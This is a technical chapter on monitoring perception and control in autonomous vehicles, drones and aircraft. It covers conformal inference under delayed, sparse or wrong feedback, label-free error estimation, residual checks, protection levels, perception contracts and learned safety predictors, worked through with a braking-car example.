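Adaptive conformal inference assumes that the car can check after every frame whether its last forecast missed, using a correct sensor reading. In practice, a forecast for one second ahead can't be checked until 20 frames later, an expensive sensor may supply the truth for only one frame in a hundred, and that sensor may be wrong. Late or rare feedback weakens the long-run guarantee, and wrong feedback can leave the measured miss rate exactly on target while the true miss rate is 100%.

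### Twenty unchecked forecasts

A car that forecasts one second ahead in every frame always has 20 forecasts it can't yet check. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, adapt the update rule to a delay of τ frames:

α(t+τ) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

As before, α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and err(t) is 1 if the set for frame t missed. With τ = 20, the level for frame 21 depends only on what happened at frame 1, and the level for frame 41 depends only on frames 1 and 21. In effect, the car runs 20 copies of the original rule, which are each updated once a second and share only the list of recent errors.

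The original bound applies to each copy, and the 20 bounds add up. If all copies start at the same level α(1), the miss rate over T frames differs from the target by at most

(τ/T) × (max(α(1), 1 − α(1))/γ + 1)

With a target and starting level of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, this bound is 1,820/T, compared with 91/T without the delay. It is still above 100% after one minute, which makes it useless, but falls to 2.5 percentage points after an hour. The delay also raises the limit on excess misses from 11 to 220, so up to 28% of forecasts can miss in the first minute and up to 10.3% in the first hour.

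The longest run of misses also grows by a factor of 20. Each copy can miss 12 times in a row, so the car can miss 240 frames in a row, travelling 240 m at 20 m/s. A step size of 0.2 would reduce the limit on excess misses to 30, but a single miss would then take one copy's level below zero. That copy's next four sets, one per second, would contain every possible reading, while the other 19 copies would be unaffected.

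Separate copies make the proof simple, but the car could instead keep a single level and update it as each outcome arrives. From a level of 0.1, twelve consecutive misses take the level below zero. By the time the twelfth outcome arrives, the car has issued 19 more forecasts that may also miss, so the longest run of misses is 31 frames, compared with 240 for separate copies. The same reasoning limits the excess to 28 misses. But the late misses push the level further below zero, so the sets would stay unlimited for about ten seconds after such a run.

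### How long past errors stay useful

These bounds hold for any data, but the width of the sets depends on how long errors stay correlated. El Halabi and Brandt therefore use the ratio r = τ/L as a diagnostic, where τ is the delay and L is the memory length, the number of frames after which the correlation has dropped to 37%. If neighbouring errors have correlation φ, errors k frames apart have correlation φ^k, so L = −1/ln φ. With φ = 0.99, L is about 100 frames and r is 0.2 for the one-second forecast, so 82% of the correlation remains when the feedback arrives. With φ = 0.85, r is above 3 and 4% remains.

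They tested the ratio on simulated error sequences, most of them 7,000 steps long, with delays of 1 to 40 steps. Their main measure was the interval score, which is the width of the set plus a penalty for misses, so lower is better. When the errors were independent, the delay made no difference, because past errors carry no information about the next one. When the errors were correlated, r predicted the score much better than the delay alone, and the scatter between sequences fell by 79%.

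When r was below about 1, the adaptive sets mostly scored better than they did for independent errors. The best score was about 2.3, compared with 4.15 for independent errors, but coverage in these cases was only 83% to 86% instead of 90%. The advantage disappeared when r was above 1. The ratio worked less well for other kinds of dependence. It reduced the scatter by 46% when only the size of the errors persisted, and by 9% to 27% when the errors switched at random between two regimes.

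El Halabi and Brandt knew the memory length because they had chosen it. A car would have to estimate it, and a sudden change, such as driving into a tunnel, has no memory length. In their simulations of sudden shifts, longer delays generally led to larger drops in coverage.

They also bound how far the miss probability at a single moment is from the target, assuming that conditions follow a stationary random process. The mean squared deviation is at most

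S × ((1 + γ)D/γ + γ/2)

where D is the average change in the ideal level during the delay and S is the largest rate at which the miss probability changes with the level. If S is 1 and the ideal level changes by 0.005 per second on average, the best step size is 0.1. The bound then allows a typical deviation of 32 percentage points, which is hardly a guarantee for a single frame.

### One label in a hundred

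Suppose the braking car has a lidar that uses too much power to run all the time, so the car switches it on for a randomly chosen 1% of frames. In those frames, the car can compare the camera's distance estimate with the lidar's. Here it is easier to adjust the margin q directly, in metres. With a label in every frame, the margin would grow by γ(1−α) after a miss and shrink by γα after a hit. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, divide each observed update by the probability p(t) of getting a label:

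q(t+1) = q(t) + (γ/p(t)) × (err(t) − α)

The margin stays the same on frames without a label. With γ = 1 cm, α = 10% and p = 1%, a labelled miss widens the margin by 90 cm and a labelled hit narrows it by 10 cm. Each labelled update is multiplied by 100, so the average change per frame is the same as if the lidar were always on.

For a constant step size and a constant p, the miss rate differs from the target by at most

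(B/γ + 1/p)/T

where B is the largest possible error. With B = 10 m, this is 1,100/T, or 1.5 percentage points after an hour. With a label in every frame it would be 1.4 points, so doing without 99% of the labels seems to cost almost nothing.

This bound is too tight to hold on every single drive. An hour contains about 720 labels, and a miss rate estimated from 720 labels has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues state the bound for every run, but their proof averages over which frames get a label. If no labels arrive, a margin that starts too narrow stays too narrow.

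In *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) instead give a guarantee for the expected miss rate. Their bound depends on the smallest labelling probability, so a single place with rare labels weakens it for the whole run. They tested the method on locating devices in three buildings from wireless signal strengths. Labels arrived for 50%, 30% or 10% of samples, depending on the building, and over 2,400 samples the miss rate approached its target of 10%.

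### When labels depend on the error

If the labelling probability p is constant but unknown, using the wrong value does little harm because it has the same effect as changing the step size. Errors in p matter more if the probability varies. Suppose a road alternates between sun and shade too quickly for the margin to adjust, with equal numbers of frames in each, and the car gets labels for 2% of sunny frames but only 0.5% of shaded ones. If it weights all labels equally, 10% of labelled frames will be misses. The miss rate could then be 5% in the sun and 30% in the shade, for a true average of 17.5%. Dividing each label's weight by the correct labelling probability corrects the average.

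The probability of getting a label may also depend on the error. For example, fog can stop the lidar from providing labels in the same frames where it causes camera errors. If a label is three times as likely after a hit as after a miss, the rule still keeps the miss rate at 10% on labelled frames, but the miss rate over all frames is 25%. If a label is three times as likely after a miss, for example because a human mostly intervenes when something goes wrong, the miss rate over all frames is only 3.6% and the margin is wider than necessary.

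The car could correct for this by weighting the labeled frames if both probabilities were known. But it can't estimate them from its own data, because the data don't show which unlabeled frames were misses. If misses never get a label, weighting can't correct for them at all.

### A robot that asks for help

Zhao and colleagues used their method in interactive imitation learning, in which a robot learns from a human expert's demonstrations and can ask for more while it works. The robot puts a margin around its planned action and asks for help when the margin becomes too wide.

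In simulation, the robot learned to carry a cup to a certain spot, and partway through the experiment the expert began to prefer another one. With the new method, the share of steps with expert feedback rose at once from about 20% to about 60%. With a comparison method that relies on disagreement between several trained networks, the share stayed near 30%, perhaps because all the networks had learned the old spot and still agreed. The new method's miss rate peaked at 40% and settled at about 20%, while the comparison method's reached 100% and settled at about 40%. When the expert's preference didn't change, the two methods did about equally well.

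Another test used a real robot arm that wiped a line off a whiteboard. When the expert switched from straight strokes to a zigzag, the robot asked for help more often. After retraining, it made a more distinct zigzag than it did with two of the three comparison methods.

The researchers set the chance of unrequested feedback in these experiments, so it was known. On the real arm, the program prompted the expert at random with a probability of 20%. People watching a robot normally step in when it is about to spill something, so their labels would depend on the error. The simulated task lasted at most 100 steps and the margins reset every episode, which leaves little time for a long-run guarantee to take effect. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite.

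### Labels with random errors

Labels can also be wrong. Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, study a system that sorts images into K classes. With a known probability ε, a class drawn at random from all K replaces the correct label. If the update rule treats these labels as correct, the true miss rate ends up below the target α by

(ε/(1 − ε)) × (1 − α − average set size/K)

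Suppose the braking car classifies the object ahead into one of ten classes and a remote operator supplies the labels, 5% of which are random. If the set contains one class, a random label falls outside it nine times out of ten, which adds false misses in 4.5% of frames. The rule compensates by enlarging the sets. If they still contain about one class on average, the true miss rate is 5.8% instead of the 10% target. The true miss rate exceeds 10% only if the sets contain more than nine of the ten classes on average.

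To correct this, Xi and colleagues change the loss function behind the update. The effect is to replace err(t) with

(observed miss − ε × share of classes outside the set)/(1 − ε)

On average, this equals the true miss rate. The coverage error then shrinks like 1/√T, more slowly than the 1/T for correct labels, because the random errors take time to average out. One test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 15% of labels replaced at random. The correction reduced the gap between coverage and its 90% target from 8.4 percentage points to 0.2, and the average set from 171 classes to 13.

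The correction is valid only if the noise is uniform and its rate is known. It doesn't cover systematic errors, such as those from an operator who always mistakes dark cars for shadows or a sensor with a constant offset.

### A camera that confirms its own error

A camera that always overestimates distance by 3 m passes every check against its own later readings. When a braking car is 70 m from a stopped car, its camera reads 73 m. The braking car forecasts a reading of 72 m for the next frame, and the camera reads 72 m, so the forecast error is zero.

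If the designer caps the level at 0.1, so that the sets never become empty, every set contains the next reading and measured coverage is 100%. But the margin is zero and the true distance is 69 m, so the sets' coverage of the true distance is 0%. It stays at 0% if each reading also fluctuates by up to 0.5 m. Two successive readings can then differ by up to 1 m and the margin may grow to 1 m, but each forecast is still at least 2.5 m too long.

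A controller that trusts these sets has no reason to allow for the offset, so the car brakes too late and hits the obstacle.

An accurate camera facing a car 73 m away would produce the same readings as the biased camera facing one 70 m away, so no algorithm that uses only these readings and the car's own speed can detect the bias. An error that grows with distance is easier to detect. If the camera overestimates by 5%, its readings fall by 1.05 m per frame although the car moves only 1 m.

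### What independence has to mean

The obvious remedy is a second sensor, such as a radar, that is "independent" of the camera. Engineers may use this word for sensors from different suppliers or sensors that rely on different physics, but neither is enough here. Comparing the two sensors reveals only the difference between their errors:

measured error = camera error − radar error

If both sensors overestimate by 3 m, the measured error is zero.

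The two sensors' errors don't have to be independent if the radar's error has a known bound. If the radar is always within 0.5 m of the true distance, the car can add 0.5 m to its margin. The wider set then contains the true distance whenever the original set contains the radar's reading.

Without such a bound, the radar's error must be independent of the camera's, given the true distance and the conditions. Suppose each sensor overestimates by 3 m in 1% of frames. If these errors are independent, both occur in one frame in 10,000. If spray from a lorry causes both, they may occur together in one frame in 100, and the radar then never reveals the camera's error.

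The reference also has to be right on average, because statistical independence isn't enough. If a radar always reads 3 m too long, its error is constant and therefore independent of everything, but comparing the camera with the radar won't reveal the same offset in the camera.

Shared causes are easy to overlook:

- If the network learned distances from recordings made with the same radar, it probably learned the radar's offset too.
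- If both sensors' readings reach the controller 150 ms late, both distances are 3 m too long at 20 m/s.
- A wrong entry for where the sensors sit on the car can shift both distances by the same amount.

The check with the parking sensor shares fewer of these causes, but it comes only after the car has stopped.

### Reconstructing a force from recorded motion

Sometimes nobody can measure the true value, but a computer can reconstruct it from what happened next. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots under unknown disturbances, such as a small drone in the wind. It estimates the residual, which is the difference between the robot's real motion and the motion its standard model predicts. To do this, it divides the change between two recorded states by the time between them, then subtracts the model's prediction.

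The braking car could estimate its grip on the road in the same way. If its speed falls from 20 to 19.8 m/s in one 50 ms frame under full braking, the car can calculate by the end of that frame that it is decelerating at 4 m/s² instead of 5. But dividing by such a short interval magnifies measurement errors. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.01 m/s, the estimated deceleration can be wrong by 0.4 m/s².

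In Pan and colleagues' system, a small neural network learns the residual during flight and is updated twice a second. Conformal prediction, weighted towards recent data, bounds the network's error, and the controller adds this bound to a barrier condition. The simplest version treats the reconstructed residual as the truth, and Pan and colleagues note that its validity depends on how good the reconstruction is.

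A second version compares predicted states with recorded ones and assumes that motion and residual are smooth. If the error in the residual can't change quickly, a large error now will persist and push the prediction visibly off course. The theorem therefore bounds the error in the residual by

C/2 + (H + 2)q

where q bounds the error in the predicted state, H is the largest rate at which the learned residual changes with the state, and C is the largest rate at which the mismatch between learned and true residual can change over time.

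The proof uses predictions over a full unit of time, but the scores that determine q cover a single step, which lasts 0.01 s in the simulation. An unmodelled acceleration of 1 m/s² changes the speed by 0.01 m/s during one step. If time is measured in seconds, the term 2q would therefore have to be 200q. The smoothness constants are also assumptions, and a sudden gust may violate them.

The simulations used a coverage target of 60%, with 100 control steps per second. If misses were independent, the probability that the bound holds at every step for one second would be practically zero. Yang and colleagues' 75% bound has the same problem. In a physical test, a 38-gram drone flew a figure of eight in a 7.6 m/s wind and kept a safe distance from two obstacles. This is encouraging, but it is an empirical result rather than a guarantee.

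The method also needs accurate positions. A constant error in the drone's recorded position largely cancels when the program subtracts one recorded state from the next, so the estimated wind may be right while the drone flies too close to an obstacle.

### A monitor for unfamiliar conditions

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses observed outcomes to decide when to raise an alarm. Inputs that look unlike the training data aren't always dangerous, though many monitors raise an alarm for them. In the paper's simulation of a cart balancing a pole, changing gravity or the pole's length or mass often made the motion look very unlike the training data, but the controller still kept the pole up.

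Their monitor instead predicts the system's path over the next few steps and calculates how close it comes to violating a safety requirement. For the braking car, this could be the smallest distance to the obstacle. Adaptive conformal inference puts a margin around the prediction. If the predicted smallest distance is 2 m and the margin is 3 m, a collision is possible, so the monitor would warn the driver. Unfamiliar conditions widen the margin and cause more false alarms, so the monitor keeps learning and chooses between several predictors as conditions change.

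They tested it on a one-tenth-scale car among fixed obstacles and on a race car among moving ones. They report that it caught a high share of violations in time and that continued learning limited false alarms even in unfamiliar conditions.

The monitor has the usual long-run guarantee of adaptive conformal inference, but Lin and colleagues assume that it has error-free data on the map, the system's state and the obstacles. If the monitor got its distances from the camera that reads 3 m too long, its predictions would match the later readings and the margin would stay narrow.

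The feedback is also late, because the smallest distance over the next 20 steps is known only after those steps. If the car brakes after an alarm and no collision follows, nobody learns whether one would have happened without braking or whether the alarm was justified, and no weighting can replace that missing outcome.

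## What can be monitored when ground truth never arrives?

A car on a new road may have only its camera images and the labelled recordings from before deployment. Estimating its error rate from these requires an assumption about how the new road differs from the recorded ones.

Suppose the braking car's network must detect whether a stopped car is ahead, and the team has 1,000 labelled images. Two rear reflectors are visible in 500 of them, and all 500 show a stopped car. The other 500 show only a dark patch on the road, which is a stopped car in 100 images and a shadow in 400. The network reports a car when it detects reflectors and a clear road otherwise, so it misses a stopped car in 10% of the 1,000 images.

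On the new road, 250 of 1,000 images show reflectors and 750 show a dark patch. This could mean either of two things:

- There are fewer stopped cars, but they look the same as before. One stopped car in six still appears as a dark patch, so there are 300 stopped cars and the network misses 50 of them, or 5% of images.
- A dark patch is a stopped car as often as before, one time in five. The network then misses 150 cars, or 15% of images.

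The images are identical in both cases, but the error rate has halved in one and risen by half in the other. Researchers call the case with fewer cars label shift, and the case where each kind of image is as likely to contain a car as before covariate shift. If neither assumption holds, the dark patches could all be shadows or all be cars, and the network could miss a car in 0% to 75% of images.

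Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that this problem is general. Even if we know the exact distributions of the labelled data and the new images, we can calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new images only if further assumptions fix the probability of each label for each new image. In their proof, they take two sets of label probabilities that both fit the data. They construct a classifier that outputs "no car" wherever a car is more likely under the first set than under the second, and "car" wherever it is less likely. This classifier makes more errors under the first set than under the second, and no number of unlabelled images can show which set is correct.

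The same obstacle affects prediction sets. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that unlabelled data can't guarantee coverage for each class if both the images and their meaning may change.

Practical estimators therefore rely on an assumption made in advance. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), they commonly assume that each image keeps its meaning. In the example, such an estimator would report 15% even if the true figure were 5%. The data rarely help in choosing the assumption, since the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify without labels, as *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out.

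Garg and colleagues also propose their own estimator, based on the network's confidence. On labelled data, they choose a threshold so that the share of images with lower confidence equals the error rate. The estimated error rate on new images is the share that falls below the same threshold. On most of their image collections, the estimate was within about 5 percentage points of the true error rate. When the new images showed object subtypes missing from the training data, it was off by about 7 to 18 points on average.

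*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises existing estimators for taking all their evidence from the model under test, and adds a second, more general model. For radar detectors, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that most estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. The method uses the mix of classes in the training data as its reference, so it presumably works best if that mix stays similar. A 10-point error is far too large for a car that has to stop in 99% of approaches. An average over many images also doesn't show whether the current image is wrong.

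Without ground truth, a monitor can check whether several measurements contradict each other, whether the current output is compatible with a dangerous state, or whether similar scenes led to danger in the past. These checks are easier than estimating accuracy, but each needs an assumption that the images alone can't confirm.

### Measurements that have to fit together

A satellite navigation receiver must find four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error. Each satellite provides one distance measurement, so four satellites are enough and a fifth makes a check possible. The receiver uses least squares to find the position that best fits all five measurements, then computes the residuals, which are the differences between the measured distances and the distances implied by that position. Large residuals show that at least one measurement is wrong. In aviation, this is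 called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM).

A camera can do the same if it measures more than it needs. Suppose the stopped car is known to be 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high. At 40 m, the braking car's camera, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, should show it 45 pixels wide and 37.5 pixels high. If the network misplaces one side and reports a width of 42 pixels, the width implies a distance of 42.9 m while the height still implies 40 m, and this disagreement shows that something is wrong.

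If the network instead reports 42 by 35 pixels, both dimensions give a distance of 42.9 m. The residuals are zero, so the monitor misses an error of 2.9 m. It misses the same error if the network measures perfectly but the stopped car is 1.68 m wide and 1.4 m high.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) applies this check to an aircraft approaching a runway. A network locates the four corners of the runway in the image, which gives eight pixel coordinates, and predicts a standard deviation for each. The aircraft's pose (its position and orientation) has only six numbers. A program finds the pose that best fits the eight coordinates, calculates where the corners should appear from that pose, and divides the difference between each located and calculated coordinate by the predicted standard deviation.

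If the errors are independent and follow the predicted normal distributions, the sum of the squared results has a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom. A threshold of about 23 then causes one false alarm in 100,000 images. (The algorithm as printed rejects images whose sum has a high probability density, which is the wrong way round, but the text describes the test correctly.)

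In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No pose fitted both the correct near end and the misplaced far end, so the residuals were large. Valentin and colleagues then added the same error to the predictions for their validation images, and the residuals were clearly separated from those of the unaltered predictions. The test used one large error, so it doesn't show how small an error the monitor can detect.

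The check also raises alarms over harmless errors if the predicted standard deviations are too small, and misses real faults if they are too large. They were slightly too small on the validation images. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use, but the same correction is not guaranteed to be right in fog.

They also note that detection becomes harder as the corners' errors become more correlated, and impossible if the correlation is perfect. Suppose an airport has two parallel runways of the same size. If the network detects the wrong one, its four corners fit together perfectly, so the monitor raises no alarm while the aircraft approaches the wrong runway.

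### How large an undetected error can be

An image that passes the residual test may still contain a fault. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, therefore calculate a protection level, a bound that the position error exceeds only with a stated small probability, even if the test has missed a fault. For each coordinate of the pose, the formula is

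protection level = g × λ + k × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the coordinate under ordinary noise, and k is the number of standard deviations needed for the accepted risk. λ is the residual size, in units of the noise, at which the test misses a fault with exactly the permitted probability. g is the error in the coordinate per unit of residual, for the worst fault on a stated list.

Suppose the braking car's width and height measurements each have a noise of 1 pixel and a fault in one image in 10,000. The team accepts one false alarm in 100,000 images and the same total risk of an error beyond the protection level, split equally between noise and faults.

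1. At 40 m, the width changes by 1.125 pixels per metre and the height by 0.94. Together they give σ = 0.68 m. With k = 4.6, noise contributes 3.1 m.
2. The false-alarm rate sets the alarm threshold at 4.4 noise units. One of the two measurements is faulty in one image in 5,000, so the test may miss 2.5% of faults without exceeding its half of the risk. This makes λ about 6.4.
3. If the width alone is wrong by 1 pixel, the estimated distance changes by 0.52 m and the residual by 0.64 units, so g is 0.82 m per unit. (For the height, g is only 0.57.) Faults therefore contribute 5.2 m.

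The protection level is 8.3 m, although noise typically causes an error of only 0.7 m. The earlier 3-pixel mistake in the width changes the residual by 1.9 units, so the test would usually miss it.

In aviation, the system compares the protection level with an alert limit, the largest error that is still safe, and switches to other instruments if the protection level is larger. The braking proof allows an error of 3 m, which is less than this camera's protection level, so the car couldn't use the camera unless it braked at 49.3 m instead of 44 m or reduced the pixel noise to about 0.36 pixels. Reducing the noise would work because the protection level is proportional to it.

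Bruvik and colleagues used the same probabilities for a simulated runway 3 km long and 50 m wide, again with 1 pixel of noise. At a distance of 1 km, the protection level along the runway was over 400 m with the four corners alone and below 26 m with 30 keypoints. At 2 km with four corners, it was over 700 m along the runway, and between 24 m and 52 m sideways and in height. When another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation, these figures fell to under 140 m along the runway, about 2.5 m sideways and 6 m in height. Knowing the pitch helps because, when the runway is seen almost head-on, moving along it changes the image in nearly the same way as a change in pitch.

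These figures are calculated bounds. Bruvik and colleagues leave tests on real runway images to future work, so nobody has yet measured how often real errors exceed the bounds.

The list of faults is the main assumption. Bruvik and colleagues explain that without such a list, the protection level would be infinite, because a fault that looks exactly like a different pose leaves no residual. With four corners, they can allow for only one faulty corner at a time, since the other three must be enough to determine the pose. They also assume that each keypoint fails independently with a probability of one in 10,000. Historical records support such figures for satellites, but no comparable records exist for neural networks.

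It seems doubtful that the corners fail independently. If they did, both far corners would fail together in only one image in 100 million, but when the network placed the runway's end 184 m too close, it misplaced both. The residual test caught that error because it was large. The test might miss a smaller shift of the whole runway end, and a protection level that allows for only one faulty corner wouldn't cover it. With extra keypoints, the protection level can allow for two faults at a time, but all the points along a misidentified edge could still fail together.

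### Acting on the worst possible state

Directly checking a perception contract requires the true state. Miao and colleagues instead use the contract's preimage, the set of all states that could have produced the current output. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these states were the true one. If the estimated distance to an obstacle were 44 m, the braking car would respond as if it were 41 m.

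This protects the car even against a constant offset, but the contract has to allow for the offset, so someone must have measured it beforehand.

Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system never leaves its invariant set under three conditions:

- The preimage always contains the true state.
- The controller would be safe with perfect perception.
- Any action that keeps a riskier state in the invariant set also does so for a less risky one.

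The last condition can fail if a lorry is close behind, since braking harder is then not always safer.

They tested the method on a simulated cruise-control system that has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. Two networks detect the lane and the other car, and a depth camera helps convert the detections into distances. They trained a Bayesian neural network to approximate the preimage. Its weights are random, so repeated queries return a range of possible states. The training data came from three hours of simulated driving in 20 weather conditions.

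The test had 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six weather conditions and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With learned perception, only the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe. The correction kept those nine safe and prevented a violation in 33 of the other 45. In these 33 scenarios, the car took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so the method didn't succeed simply by stopping the car.

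In the 12 remaining scenarios, the logs showed that the preimage sometimes did not contain the true state. On separate test data, the preimage contained the true state in 91.2% of cases. The theorem requires the preimage to contain the true state at every step, so the 33 successes are an empirical result.

Each of the three controllers faced 15 of the 45 unsafe scenarios, but nine of the 12 failures occurred with one controller, three with another and none with the third. Gaps in the contract evidently matter more for some controllers than for others. The published results don't show whether the third controller avoided the states where the contract was wrong or tolerated them better.

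The method gives little warning when the contract is wrong. If none of the listed states lies in the invariant set, an assumption must have failed, and a designer could use this as an alarm. But a wrong list would not trigger the alarm if at least one of its states were in the invariant set.

### Predicting danger from images

Residual checks and preimages both need a description of the system's state. In some systems, the controller turns images directly into commands and no equations are available for how the machine moves. For such systems, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, train networks to estimate from the last few images how likely the system is to be safe a given number of frames later. Some of their predictors make this estimate directly, while others first forecast future images, or compressed versions of them, and then assess safety from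 those forecasts.

The predicted probabilities of safety should be calibrated, so that about 90% of the situations with a prediction of 90% turn out to be safe. Mao and colleagues first adjust the raw predictions to match recorded outcomes. They then sort a separate set of recorded predictions into bins by value, draw many random samples from each bin, and compare the average prediction in each sample with the share of safe outcomes. Conformal prediction turns these differences into an error bound for the bin. With a bound of 6 percentage points, a prediction of 90% becomes a range from 84% to 96%.

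The tests used a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a small physical car that had to stay in its lane. The target was for the bounds to contain the calibration error in 95% of cases. On test data, they did so in 96.2%, 96.1% and 98.5% of cases, respectively, and the average bounds were 9.2, 4.1 and 6.3 percentage points.

The guarantee applies to the average over a bin, so a foggy scene with a 9% chance of safety can get a prediction of 90% if the other scenes in the bin are clear and safer. The theorem covers only another random sample from the same stored bin, so the good coverage on separate test data is an empirical finding.

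Calibration also assumes that new drives come from the same distribution as the stored ones. Mao and colleagues expect the intervals to widen in unfamiliar situations, but the bound for each bin is fixed before deployment. If the network's confidence is wrongly high on a snowy road, the method applies the bound for high-confidence predictions.

In the racing simulation, the network that judges images classified 0.4% of unsafe images as safe under normal conditions, but 52.8% when the forecast images looked very different from the training data.

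To reduce such errors, they adapt the network during operation without labels. A program makes several altered versions of each image, such as by rotating it or changing the contrast, and adjusts the network so that its answers agree and become more confident. This reduced the 52.8% to 7.1%. The rate fell from 18.3% to 9.2% for the physical car and from 21.5% to 16.7% for the cart. The method assumes that the alterations don't affect safety and that agreement indicates a correct answer. If the network wrongly classifies every version as safe, the adjustment makes it more confident in the wrong answer. The shift in these tests came mainly from distortions in the forecast images, so the results are weak evidence about performance in fog or on new roads.

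The braking car would need a warning at least 40 frames before the predicted collision, because it takes 40 m to stop. Longer forecasts are less reliable. In the racing simulation, predictors that could output only "safe" or "unsafe" missed 17–29% of unsafe outcomes 60 frames ahead and 34–54% at 180 frames.

### What the vehicle can do after an alarm

| Monitor | Main assumption | Detects | Misses | Possible response |
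|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual check with protection level | Faults are on the list and have the assumed probabilities | Measurements that no pose fits | Faults that fit a wrong pose | Discard the image and use other instruments |
| Preimage of a perception contract | The listed states include the true one | Outputs that a dangerous state could have produced | Errors larger than the contract allows | Act as if the riskiest state were true |
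| Safety-chance prediction | New drives resemble the stored ones | Scenes like those that led to danger before, including through controller mistakes | Dangerous scenes that look safe | Slow down or switch to a backup controller |

All three monitors can miss the same error. Suppose snow covers the edges of the stopped car, so that it looks smaller in both directions and the network overestimates its distance by 5 m. Width and height still agree, so the residuals are small. If the contract comes from recordings on dry roads, the preimage doesn't contain the true distance. The safety predictor's input looks like a car farther away, which was harmless in its training data.

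If a monitor raises an alarm, an aircraft 1 km from the runway can abort the landing or use other instruments, but a car whose only distance sensor is a camera can do little except brake. At 20 images a second, one false alarm in 100,000 images means an unnecessary emergency stop about every 83 minutes, if the images are independent. A higher alarm threshold would make these stops rarer but would increase λ and therefore the protection level. The preimage method avoids this trade-off because the controller becomes more cautious as the range of possible states grows.

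A network that predicts the chance of staying safe learns what happens when the usual controller keeps driving, so its estimate no longer applies once a backup controller takes over. The team needs separate evidence that the backup is safe from any state where the alarm might occur.
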